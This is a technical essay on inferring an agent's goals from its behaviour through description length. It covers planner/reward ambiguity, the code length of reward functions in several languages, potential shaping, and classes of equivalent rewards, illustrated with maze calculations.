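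The best score also has a flaw, because it penalizes a goal too heavily when the language can express it in many ways. If 1,000 expressions share the goal's weight equally, the complexity penalty on each is about 10 bits too large. The total evidence avoids this problem because it adds the shares back together. A sensible estimator would first merge the rewards that express the same goal, then take the best score.

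Ramachandran and Amir themselves prefer the average reward under the posterior, because the posterior usually has several peaks. They prove that the optimal policy for this average minimises the expected loss for someone who wants to imitate the agent. The average is a poor choice for measuring goal-directedness. In the corridor it would put an eighth of the reward in each of eight cells, which takes longer to describe than any single goal and matches none of the goals the agent is suspected of having.

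### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

All of these calculations assume that the analyst knows the planner, whether softmax or epsilon-greedy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They consider a human whose planning is irrational in unknown ways, and an observer who knows the environment perfectly and knows what the person would do in every state. They define a planner as any function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill and biases. The observer's task is to split the person's policy π into a planner p and a reward R such that p(R) = π.

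Observation alone does not restrict R, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores its input and outputs π. Unlike the usual ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, this one may persist no matter how many environments the observer sees the person in. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, for any policy a helper adopts, there is some reward under which it falls short by at least half the worst possible amount. They regard the problem as an instance of Hume's claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is".

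The natural remedy is a simplicity prior over planners and rewards together. They argue that it fails, by constructing three degenerate splits that work for any policy:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a greedy planner, which takes whatever action pays most immediately, with a policy-copying reward
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes whatever action pays *least*, with the negative of that copying reward.

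All three degenerate splits are close to the shortest possible. Applying a planner to its reward is a simple operation that produces π, so no split can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each degenerate split is a program for π with a short wrapper around it. In any language where these wrappers add at most c bits, all three are within c bits of the minimum.

Separately, whatever the true planner p and reward R are, −p and −R produce the same policy, where −p is the planner that reverses the sign of its reward and then does what p would do. The two minus signs cancel, and they add almost nothing to the description length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person who competently pursues something from one who tries to avoid it and always fails.

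They also argue that the split a reasonable observer would choose takes longer to describe than the degenerate ones. This part of the case is weaker, and they present it as a conjecture. A reasonable split has to specify every bias numerically, including why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Judgements of what counts as irrational vary between cultures, between people, and within one person depending on the order in which questions are asked. Nobody has yet found a simple procedure for inferring values from behaviour, though people have long looked for one.

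Penalizing computing time, which was Kosoy's remedy for short but slow planners, doesn't help here, because the planner that always outputs π runs about as fast as π. The penalty also fails to rule out the two greedy splits if the planner can read the reward's program, because the planner can find the copy of the policy in that program and run it directly. Limiting only the planner's length, or only the reward's, leaves at least one degenerate split possible. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that one could divide the states into two sets and use a different degenerate split on each.

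### Replies

The most developed reply accepted the first part of the argument but rejected the conjecture. Every degenerate split contains a program for the policy. If the shortest such program applies the true planner to the true reward, then the true split is shorter than all three degenerate ones, if only slightly, and a search that goes strictly by length finds it first. The critic argued that showing the human split is very complex proves nothing, since human behaviour is very complex too. The split should be compared with the shortest program that generates the same behaviour. The critic added that the same argument would apply to physics, where one can "explain" all events by an empty initial state and a law that simply lists them, yet simplicity still seems to work as a guide to natural laws.

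Armstrong's answer relied on the person's biases. The true split makes it possible to calculate how far the person falls short of their own values in every state, whereas the degenerate splits give the same shortfall everywhere. The true split must therefore be long enough to generate both the policy and this complicated table of shortfalls, which makes it longer than the degenerate splits unless the table follows from the policy in some simple way. He conceded that such a way isn't impossible, and that the first part of the argument has much stronger formal support than the second. He also thought that excluding the three degenerate splits would take only two bits but achieve little, because others nearly as bad would replace them.

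The critic argued that the reversed split is slightly longer, because putting two cancelling minus signs in a theory, which is possible in any science, adds a few symbols. That is fair, but changing the programming language can shift the result by more than a few symbols, so the difference is a weak basis for deciding whether somebody wants a thing or its opposite. Another commenter thought the correct split was very unlikely to be the shortest of the many splits of similar length.

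### What a fixed planner buys and what it assumes

Even if the critic is right about humans, a measure of goal-directedness has a problem if the estimator may choose any planner. Every policy with a short description would count as goal-directed, whether or not it has anything to do with a goal. For example, an agent in the maze that always moves left ends up against a wall and keeps pushing. The planner "always go left", with a reward of zero, describes its 40 moves in a few bits. The gain is over 70 bits, which is more than the gain for the agent that made 38 good moves out of 40.

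Fixing the planner rules out that split, because the planner can no longer encode the policy. The reward can still encode it, but its description is then as long as the policy's, so it gives no compression.

Even a fixed family of planners can still allow the reversed split. An agent with an error rate above three quarters takes the best move less often than chance would, so averaging over all rates from 0 to 1 includes anti-rational planners. Suppose an agent pushes against a wall 40 times. This is never the best move, so all 40 moves are mistakes whatever the goal is. Unbroken mistakes are predictable, however, and the averaged code needs only 68.8 bits for the moves. After adding 6 bits to specify a goal, the estimator still gives a gain of about 5 bits, even though the agent never moved and almost any cell would serve as the goal. Capping the error rate at three quarters raises the code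 length of these moves to 85.4 bits, which removes the gain. The same cap changes the code length of the 38-out-of-40 record by less than half a bit. The cap is a very mild example of what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, meaning one about rewards or rationality that observation can't supply.

They had a more ambitious goal than computing a score. The post *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes Dennett's intentional stance, which people adopt to predict behaviour, from a stance they adopt to learn what somebody wants in order to satisfy it. An estimator of compression gain needs only the predictive stance. If two rewards tie, the gain is the same whichever one the agent "really" has, and with a fixed planner the gain is well defined even when the reward isn't uniquely determined.

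Fixing the planner makes the estimator treat the agent's systematic errors as preferences. Suppose that in each of eight episodes an agent takes the same wrong turn at the same junction. At an error rate of 0.05, those eight mistakes take about 47 bits to encode. A reward bonus for the wrong turn takes 8 bits and is encoded only once, so the best-scoring reward will include it, and the estimator will report that the agent prefers the detour. A planner that habitually takes the wrong turn would explain the moves equally well, but fixing the planner rules it out. More data makes the wrong answer more certain. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) gives the general condition that, with unlimited data, assuming softmax rationality leads to the correct optimal policies only if the agent takes the optimal actions most often.

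Recent work on misjudged rationality mostly concerns the milder problem of the wrong β. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that most Bayesian methods still require the designer to specify β, and it leaves inferring β from the data to future work. Its gridworld experiments used four values of β, ranging from random behaviour to optimal experts. With little data, the method did best when it assumed the expert was *less* rational than it was, and overall a slight underestimate did less harm than an overestimate. That agrees with the maze, where assuming no errors adds infinitely many bits and assuming twice the true error rate adds one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* bounds the value that a mismatched expert loses by a quantity that grows with the square of the relative mismatch, so an expert whose β is 10 percent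 off contributes a hundredth as much to the bound as one whose β is double the assumed value. Neither result covers an agent whose errors have a different shape from the one assumed.

Other fixed planners exist, and the choice of planner can make a measurable difference. University of Toronto lecture slides reproduce a comparison of models of drivers' route choices. Ramachandran and Amir's model, which assigns probabilities to individual actions, had a log probability of −7.91. A maximum-entropy model, which assigns them to whole routes, had −6.85. If the logarithms are natural, the difference is about 1.5 bits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) models agents that lose utility by gathering information, and estimates both what they want and the size of that loss. Some behavior that would otherwise count as error is then explained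 as a reasonable saving of attention.

An estimator could include several such planners and count the bits needed to specify which one it uses. Choosing from a list of four, fixed before anyone sees the data, adds 2 bits to the message. If one of the four allowed for habits, it would shorten the message in the junction example by many times that amount. The danger grows with the length of the list, since a long enough list contains the planner "always go left".

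An agent's internal algorithm may also be evidence about its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house and calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he must have the better hand. Her call fits both rewards, although they are exact opposites. Reading her algorithm would show which one she has, because one version estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. But this works only if the variables in the algorithm mean what their names suggest, and the variables in a trained neural network are unnamed.

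## Measuring the length of a reward function

The penalised score S(R) needs a length L(R) for every candidate reward. Each maze goal took 6 bits because the sender and receiver had agreed that a goal is always one of 64 cells. Few goals are that simple, and when a language has to cover a wider range of them, L(R) depends heavily on which language the analyst picks.

Suppose the maze map also marks four landmarks (a red cell, a blue cell, a brown cell and the exit), and the agent's goal is to reach the red cell and then the exit.

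### One goal in eight languages

A reward that depends only on the agent's cell can't express this goal, because the exit is worth something only after the agent has visited the red cell, and its position doesn't record that. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) use a similar task in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. A robot must reach a yellow recharging tile without touching lava, and if it steps into blue water it must dry off on a brown tile before recharging. They count two bits of history in the water rule, and warn that adding the whole history to the state makes the number of states grow exponentially. The maze goal needs one bit of memory, which doubles the 64 states to 128. The message must also specify which cell switches the bit, which takes 6 bits.

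The simplest way to encode a reward function is a table with a number for every state. At 32 bits per number, the table takes 4,096 bits and the whole message takes 4,102. Every entry here is 0 or 1, so one bit per entry would be enough, and the message would shrink to 134 bits. The bigger problem is that any table of fixed precision gives every reward function the same length, so it penalises none of them more than the others.

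A sparse list names only the states that carry a reward. It starts with the number of such states, in a code where n takes 2⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 bits. Here only the exit after a visit to red carries a reward, so the list takes 1 bit for the number and 7 for the state, and the whole message takes 14. Broad goals need long lists. "Reach any cell on the outer edge" covers 28 cells of an eight-by-eight maze, so its list takes 9 bits for the number and 6 for each cell, or 177 in total.

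Many inverse reinforcement learning methods write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as whether the agent is at the exit. Suppose the list has four features of the form "at this landmark" and twelve of the form "at this landmark after visiting that one". The goal is then a single feature, and choosing it takes 5 bits. This is shorter than the goal's description in any other language, but only because somebody put the goal on the list. An analyst who adds a feature after watching the agent has moved part of the goal's description into the list, where its bits are not counted.

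Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, use a grammar that builds goals from simpler ones with the connectives And, Or and Then. If 2 bits choose between a landmark and the three connectives, and 2 more name the landmark, then "red Then exit" takes 2 bits for the connective and 4 for each landmark, or 10 bits in total.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use temporal logic operators that describe the past: "historically" (true at every step so far), "once" (true at some step so far) and "since". The maze goal becomes "once (exit and once red)". This formula has five symbols from an alphabet of ten, so its length is about 17 bits.

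A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and follows a list of rules to change state as it reads the landmarks that the agent visits. For the maze goal it needs three states: waiting for red, waiting for the exit, and done. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) encodes an automaton as the number of states, the set of states that count as success, and the transitions that change the state. With the integer code from the sparse list, the first two parts take 3 bits each, the number of transitions takes another 3, and the two transitions take about 10, for a total of about 19 bits.

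A general programming language can express any of these goals. In Python, if p is the list of places the agent has visited in order, the goal fits in 49 characters:

`lambda p:'red'in p and'exit'in p[p.index('red'):]`

At 8 bits a character, this takes 392 bits. A small neural network with 65 inputs (64 cells and the memory bit), 16 hidden units and one output has 1,073 weights. Encoding each weight in 32 bits and the memory switch in 6 bits gives a message of 34,342 bits.

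If an agent errs on 5 percent of its moves, the sender saves about 1.63 bits per move once the receiver knows the agent's goal. Dividing each reward function's length in bits by 1.63 gives the number of moves after which naming the goal saves bits overall.

| Language | Bits | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Features, with the goal on the list | 5 | 4 |
| And/Or/Then grammar | 10 | 7 |
| Sparse list | 14 | 9 |
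| Temporal logic | 17 | 11 |
| Finite automaton | 19 | 12 |
| Table, 1 bit per entry | 134 | 82 |
| Python | 392 | 240 |
| Table, 32 bits per entry | 4,102 | 2,510 |
| Neural network, 32 bits per weight | 34,342 | about 21,000 |

After 40 moves, an analyst would report a gain with any of the first five languages, but with any of the others would report that the goal explains nothing.

### Two goals that swap places

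The choice of language can also change which of two goals is simpler. In the grammar, which has a symbol for "and", the goal "visit red and blue, in either order" takes 10 bits, and the round trip "visit red, then blue, then red again" takes 16. As automata, both goals need four states, but the either-order goal takes 38 bits and the round trip takes 30. The either-order automaton needs four transitions because it has to spell out both orders, tracking whether the agent has visited neither color, only red, only blue, or both. The round trip passes through its states in a line, so it needs only three transitions. A simplicity prior based on the grammar therefore makes the either-order goal 64 times likelier than the round trip, while one based on automata makes the round trip 256 times likelier.

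This can change what an analyst concludes about an agent. Suppose the red cell is one step from a junction and the blue cell is two steps from it, down a different branch. The agent visits red, then blue, and then walks the three steps back to red. The round-trip and either-order goals predict the moves up to blue equally well, because visiting red first is the shorter way to see both cells. After that, the either-order goal is complete and no longer predicts any moves, so each of the last three takes 2 bits to encode, compared with 0.07 under the round trip. The round trip therefore saves 5.8 bits on the moves. It takes 6 more bits to state in the grammar, so the either-order goal scores slightly better there. With automata, the round trip scores better by almost 14 bits.

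The invariance theorem doesn't settle such cases. If its constant is 1,000 bits, changing languages can shift the difference between two goals' lengths by up to 2,000 bits, so any ordering of goals that take 10 to 40 bits is consistent with the theorem. The theorem also doesn't apply to the grammar and the automata, because they aren't general-purpose languages, and the gap between their lengths for the same goal has no limit. With ten landmarks on the map, "visit all ten" takes 71 bits in the grammar. An automaton needs a separate state for each of the 1,024 sets of landmarks the agent might have visited, and takes about 119,000 bits.

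More data can outweigh the choice of language, provided the goals predict different moves. At an error rate of 5 percent, a move that one goal predicts and the other doesn't provides nearly 6 bits of evidence, so about 340 such moves would cancel a 2,000-bit disagreement between languages. Collecting that many is feasible with a simulated agent that can be run indefinitely, but not when only five demonstrations are available. With a short record, an analyst can at least compute the lengths in several languages fixed beforehand and distrust any ranking of goals that changes between them.

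### Inferring goals from a few demonstrations

The temporal-logic study by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used five demonstrations. The robot started with the rules to recharge and avoid lava, and the aim was to infer the rule about water. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues treat a goal as the set of paths that satisfy it. If every demonstration satisfies the goal, its score is the number of demonstrations times log₂(1/q), where q is the probability that random actions would satisfy it. Five demonstrations of a goal that random actions satisfy 1% of the time score 33 bits. They also rule out goals that the demonstrator satisfies less often than random actions would, because otherwise a goal and its opposite could score the same. In the maze, capping the error rate at three quarters prevents the same problem.

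Their method has no length penalty. They drew up 930 candidate rules from a small grammar and gave them equal prior weight, which amounts to about 9.9 bits per rule regardless of length. The search found the right rule in about 95 seconds and had to compute q for only 172 candidates. That rule is "whenever the robot has touched water and not dried off since, it is not on a yellow tile", which would take about 14 bits to write if every choice in their grammar were equally likely. The fixed list of candidates serves the same purpose as a length penalty. Without either, the best-scoring goal would be "follow exactly one of these five paths", which random movement almost never satisfies. That goal is the equivalent, for paths, of a policy-copying reward.

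*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* does include a length penalty, because it searches all automata over four colours, and there are infinitely many of them. It minimises

U = size of the automaton + θ × surprise of the demonstrations,

where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability that a planner pursuing the goal would produce them. This is the penalised score again, except for its units. The size is in bits, the surprise is in nats, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues set θ to 1, so a bit of automaton counts as much as 1.44 bits of behaviour.

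The algorithm proposes an automaton and finds where the demonstrator's moves are surprising under it. It then labels an alternative path as a success or a failure to reduce the surprise, and samples a small automaton that fits the labels. In the first experiment, on an eight-by-eight grid, it had two complete demonstrations and no other information about the task. In the second, it had one unfinished demonstration but started with information about recharging and lava. Its score improved sharply at around round fifteen in the first experiment, and it found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds in the second. In both, it did better than listing automata in order of size. The automata it found included the rule about drying off before recharging.

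They also differed from the true task in ways that the grid couldn't test, and many of them had exactly the same score. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that if a task requires avoiding a kind of tile that the grid lacks, no demonstration can reveal that requirement. A length penalty favours the shorter goal in such cases, so it will drop any requirement that the agent had no opportunity to violate, whether or not the agent has it.

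Velez-Ginorio and colleagues tested a length penalty against human judgement. They showed 33 people 19 drawings of an agent walking to one or more of three places, over one or two days, and asked how strongly they believed the agent had each of three desires. Their model searches expressions built from And, Or and Then, penalises long ones, and assumes the agent takes efficient routes. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at r = 0.92, compared with 0.80 for a simpler model that checked only whether the actions satisfied the desire.

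Both models contain the length penalty, so the difference between them measures the value of modelling the agent's choices, not the value of the penalty. The participants also rated only the model's own top three hypotheses. One result does show how the two parts of the code interact. When the agent visits A and then C, "A then C" and "A and C" are equally long. But "A and C" allows two equally good orders, so it gives the observed order half the probability that "A then C" does, a loss of one bit. The model and the participants both preferred "A then C", and their preference grew stronger when the agent did the same thing on a second day. The authors add that different connectives may need different priors, which would mean no longer basing the prior on length alone.

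One way to set such priors is to learn them from human goals. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom, and translated 98 of the games by hand into a small programming language. They counted 126 kinds of structure in these programs. The five most common accounted for 47.5 percent of all uses, and 63 appeared only once. A code fitted to these counts would use about 3 bits for the most common structure, which describes an object in motion that nobody is holding, and about 9 bits for a structure that appeared once.

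Davidson and colleagues score a program with a weighted sum of 89 features, including the size and depth of its syntax tree, instead of building such a code. They choose the weights so that real games score higher than randomly corrupted copies. They use the score to generate new games, and suggest that goal programs could later serve as a prior for inferring goals from behaviour. That prior would suit human players better than trained agents, because a language fitted to human games gives human goals short descriptions. An agent with a goal that no person would think of would look less goal-directed than it is.

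### Reward programs written by language models

A language model can search a general programming language far more effectively than enumeration can. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model demonstrations, and the model writes candidate reward functions in Python. An evolutionary search keeps the best candidates, and the model revises them after seeing the states they handled badly. On 20 tasks from BabyAI, a set of simulated maze problems, eight expert demonstrations were enough to find functions that perfectly separated expert states from the others. Agents trained on these functions often did as well as agents trained on the true rewards, but on a task that involves opening a matching door, they succeeded 35 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for agents trained on the true reward.

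The fitness function that drives the search is higher when the reward function gives large values to states from expert demonstrations and small values to other states. It doesn't score program length, though Sapora and colleagues attribute "implicit regularization" to the use of code. Its logarithms correspond to the bits needed to record which states came from an expert, not to the code length of the agent's actions.

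An analyst could easily add a length term by counting the program's characters, or by taking minus the logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to its text. Under the second measure, a short program is one similar to code that people write. Either measure would need some care with these programs, because the search sometimes adds terms that make a reward easier to learn from, and these lengthen the program even if the goal stays the same. In one task that involves opening two doors, such terms greatly improved the trained agent. Sapora and colleagues justify the use of code partly by noting that rewards are often much simpler to write than the policies that maximise them. A compression gain depends on the same premise, which an analyst could test by measuring the lengths of both the reward and the policy.

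### The code length of a neural reward

When the reward is a neural network, there is no short expression to count, and counting the bits in its weights gives a length that is far too large. Blier and Ollivier (2018) show this for image classifiers in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. The MNIST data set has 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and sending the correct digits to somebody who has the images takes 199,000 bits without a model. Sending the weights of a good network at 32 bits each takes more than 8.6 million bits, so by this measure the network doesn't compress the data. Even after other researchers had pruned and compressed such a network, its weights took over 400,000 bits.

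Counting weights overstates the length because most of those bits make no difference to what the network does, and because the receiver could work out the weights from the data. Prequential coding uses the second fact. The sender and receiver agree on a network, its starting weights and a training procedure, and both have the images. The sender encodes the first few labels as if all ten digits were equally likely. Both then train the network on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end. The total length is

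L = Σₖ −log₂ p(yₖ | xₖ, network trained on the earlier examples),

where xₖ is an image and yₖ its label. The sender never transmits a weight. On MNIST the message took 4,100 bits, and the network classified 99.5 percent of new images correctly. Blier and Ollivier also tried a variational code, which sends each weight with only as much precision as it needs, and the best message took 22,200 bits.

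In the maze, if both people estimate the error rate before each move as (mistakes so far + 1)/(moves so far + 2), prequential coding of the 40 moves takes 18.1 bits, the same as averaging over all error rates. This is 3.5 bits more than if they had known the best-fitting rate in advance, because they have to learn the rate from the moves. Writing the rate down as a 32-bit number would have added about nine times as many bits.

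Subtracting the code length under the final model from the prequential total therefore gives an estimate of the model's own length. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this as the area between the learning curve and the level at which it flattens out. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same subtraction but calls it a non-rigorous heuristic for crude estimates. The difficulty, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, is that every bit of the message encodes a label, so no part of it describes the weights. They prove that if the final network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the difference is, on average, at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, measured relative to the distribution of weights that the training procedure produces.

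To apply this to a reward, the analyst encodes the agent's moves instead of image labels. Inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward network to the first batch of moves, a fixed planner turns the reward into probabilities for the next batch, and so on. The total includes the bits needed to learn the reward, so the analyst can compare it directly with the total for a goal-free model, without separating out the reward's length. A reward that merely copies the policy gains no advantage. If the policy is an arbitrary table of moves, a network that copies it predicts moves no better than chance in cells it hasn't seen, so the first visits to the 63 cells take 2 bits each, or 126 in all. A network that has learned where the agent is heading can predict moves in cells the agent has never entered.

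The theorem of Yang and colleagues doesn't cover the networks that would suit such an estimator. It requires a nearly perfect fit, and a reward network that fits every move of an agent with a 5 percent error rate has learned the agent's mistakes as well as its goal. The estimated length also depends on how quickly the network learns, so two analysts who end up with the same reward will assign it different lengths if one of them used a slower training procedure or received the moves in a less informative order.

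## Different rewards that produce the same behaviour

A language that can only express "reach this cell" has 64 rewards for the 64-cell maze, and no two of them produce the same policy, so a reward and a goal each take 6 bits. A richer language can express one goal as many different rewards, some of them very long. An estimator that measures whichever reward its search returns may then assign thousands of bits to a 6-bit goal.

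### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified the best-known family of such rewards in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They wanted to speed up learning by giving agents extra rewards along the way, which can easily go wrong. Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

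Ng and colleagues prevent this by basing the extra reward on a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Their theorem says that R and R′ have the same optimal policies. To see why, follow any policy from a state s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted extra terms:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

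Every potential after the first appears twice in the sum, with opposite signs and the same discount, so it cancels. Only the starting state's potential remains. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy in state s by Φ(s), which doesn't change which policy is best.

When an episode ends, no later term cancels the final state's potential, so the shaping theorem requires that potential to be zero. At a discount of 0.9, adding 1 to the reward for every move is the same as shaping with a potential of −10 everywhere, including at the goal. Because the goal's potential is not zero, the theorem doesn't apply, and the added reward can make an agent avoid the goal.

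Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any added term not of this form changes the optimal policies for some reward and some transition rule. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had published a result similar to their theorem in 1975.

In the maze, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. In a cell d moves from the goal, shaping adds 0.1d + 0.9 to a move towards the goal, 0.1d − 0.9 to a move away from it and 0.1d to a bump into a wall. The move that enters the goal now earns 2 instead of 1, and every other move earns a nonzero reward except a step away from the goal from a cell exactly nine moves out. For an agent that starts ten moves out, shaping raises the discounted return of the direct route from 0.39 to 10.39, and that of pushing against a wall forever from the same cell from 0 to 10. The gap between the two returns does not change, and neither does the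 best move in any cell.

The description, however, is much longer. A table of the shaped reward has 252 entries, one for each of four moves in 63 cells, and takes 8,064 bits at 32 bits per entry. A language with a built-in distance function could describe this reward much more briefly, but it wouldn't help with an arbitrary potential. If each of the 63 cells has a random 32-bit potential, the reward will almost certainly need about 2,000 extra bits in any language fixed beforehand, but the optimal policy won't change.

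If the potential is the optimal value function, the shaped reward is 0 for every best move and negative for every other move, so it looks very much like a policy-copying reward. A reward that looks like a list of the policy's moves may therefore be equivalent to a shorter one, such as "reach this cell", and an estimator has to check for a short equivalent before rejecting it.

### Which changes leave behaviour alone

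Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward preserve which kinds of behaviour. Besides shaping, they consider multiplying the reward by a positive constant and a change they call S′-redistribution, which alters the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. For example, if a move slips left or right with equal probability, a reward of 1 for either outcome is equivalent to a reward of 2 for left and 0 for right. S′-redistribution also allows any reward for transitions that can't happen.

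Earlier work left open when two rewards rank all policies the same way. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the answer, which Skalse and Abate had proved.

| What stays the same | Changes that preserve it |
|---|---|
| The optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state |
| The ranking of all policies | Shaping, redistribution and positive scaling |
| The softmax policy at a fixed β | Shaping and redistribution |

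The condition for optimal policies has a precise form. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when action a is optimal in s under R₁. Here S′ is the random next state, and Ψ is the optimal value function for the new reward.

In the maze, a reward of −1 for every move equals nine times the goal reward plus shaping, with a potential of 10 in every cell except the goal. The two rewards therefore rank all policies identically. A softmax model with a fixed β still assigns different code lengths to the same behaviour, because each mistake lowers the return nine times as much under the step penalty as under the goal reward. With β = 94, a bump into the wall of a corridor ten moves from the goal takes 5.3 bits to encode under the goal reward and 47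 under the step penalty.

The policy-copying reward for the same policy is equivalent to the goal reward only in the weakest sense, that both have the same optimal policy. With the policy-copying reward, every mistake lowers the return by exactly 1, wherever it happens. A softmax agent with this reward therefore makes every wrong move equally often, as an epsilon-greedy agent does.

The class an estimator should use therefore depends on its model of behaviour:

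- An epsilon-greedy model uses only the set of best actions, so all rewards with the same optimal policies belong together.
- A softmax model with a fixed β needs the narrower class that excludes scaling. If the analyst fits β to the data, scaled rewards belong in the class too.
- Kosoy's formula uses the utility function only to decide which policies do at least as well as the agent, so it needs the class of rewards that rank policies identically.

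An estimator that treats too few rewards as equivalent adds description length for differences that never affect the agent's behaviour. Treating too many as equivalent makes the estimator combine the short description of one reward with the better predictions of another.

### Three ways to charge for a class

An estimator can charge for the shortest member of a class C, which takes min L(R) bits. It can add up the prior weight of all the members, which gives

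L(C) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−L(R)), with the sum over all R in C.

An estimator can also convert every reward to a standard form, called the canonical member, and use the description length of that form. The code length given by the total weight of a class of equivalent rewards is never longer than that of the class's shortest member, just as the total evidence over all rewards never gives a longer code than the best single reward. The canonical member's code is never shorter than the shortest member's, because the canonical member belongs to the class.

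Suppose an agent at a junction picks one of four doors, and the episode then ends. A reward is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 15, one for each door, so there are 65,536 rewards and each takes 16 bits. For the reward that gives 1 for door A and 0 for the others, the shortest reward that produces the same behaviour always takes 16 bits, but the total weight of all such rewards depends on the model of behaviour. Shaping in this example adds the same amount to all four numbers.

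| Model of behaviour | Equivalent rewards | Shortest member | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 14,400 | 16 bits | 2.2 bits |
| Softmax, fitted β | 120 | 16 bits | 9.1 bits |
| Softmax, fixed β | 15 | 16 bits | 12.1 bits |

When several rewards produce the same behaviour, the number of bits needed to describe the goal can be based on the shortest reward or on the total weight of them all. This choice can decide whether the agent appears to have a goal. Suppose the agent picks door A on each of five visits. Without a goal, the five choices take 10 bits to encode. With door A as the goal and an epsilon-greedy error rate of 0.05, they take 0.4 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the goal. Compared with using no goal, the total is about 6 bits longer if the description is based on the shortest reward, and about 7 bits shorter if it is based on the total weight.

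The 16 bits are an artefact of the table. Most of them specify how much reward each door gives, which has no effect on an epsilon-greedy agent as long as door A gives the most. With 32-bit numbers, the shortest member would take 128 bits, while the total weight would be only about 2 bits. But in a table language, total weight makes indifference look like a very complicated goal, even though a person could describe it in a few words. Rewards that are the same for all four doors have a total weight of 12 bits with the original numbers and 96 bits with 32-bit numbers, because random numbers rarely tie.

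If the length is Kolmogorov complexity and a program can convert any reward to its canonical form, the three charges differ by at most a constant. By Levin's coding theorem, if the programs that generate rewards with the same canonical form have total weight w, then a single program of about log₂(1/w) bits prints that form. The constant includes the conversion program, so in a problem this small it could easily exceed every number in the table. The large gaps arise in restricted languages such as tables and grammars, which estimators use.

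If rewards are tables or neural networks with a fixed number of weights, they all have the same length, so the shortest reward that produces the policy is a poor choice. The total probability of all the rewards that produce the policy is a better measure, and an analyst can estimate it by drawing rewards at random and counting how many do so. If rewards are short expressions in a language, the shortest one is usually a reasonable approximation to this total, and an analyst can search for it.

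In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) searched for a potential that would make a learned reward as simple as possible, so that people could read it. They measured simplicity by the average absolute reward, which favours sparse rewards, and by how little the reward changes from one step to the next. Neither measure gives a length in bits, so an analyst would still have to encode the result. In a ten-by-ten gridworld, they disguised a reward of 1 at a single goal square with shaping based on distance or on random numbers, and their method recovered something close to the original each time.

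The search was much less successful with rewards that a learning algorithm had inferred from demonstrations or preferences. In the gridworld, these rewards stayed noisy or far from the true reward after the search, and Jenner and Gleave concluded that the algorithms had learned something other than a shaped version of the true reward. An estimator that uses a learned reward therefore can't rely on shaping to shorten the reward's description. It will also count the bits needed to describe the reward's errors as if they described the agent's goal.

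### Canonical forms and reward distances

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, use a canonical form to measure how different two rewards are. Their distance is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It replaces each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the states S and S′ and the action A are independent random draws from distributions that the analyst chooses. Shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s), so subtracting the average reward for leaving s removes the effect. The term for s′ works in the same way, and the last term removes any constant shift. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards and reports √((1 − ρ)/2), which ignores scale. Two rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling are at a distance of 0.

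The canonical form of a reward can take much longer to describe than the original. Suppose a reward gives 1 for any transition into the maze's goal, including impossible ones, and the random draws are uniform over the 64 cells. The three correction terms add up to −1/64, so the canonical reward gives 63/64 for entering the goal and −1/64 for everything else. All 252 entries are now nonzero, and a list that names each rewarded move separately would need more than 2,000 bits just to name the moves, without their values.

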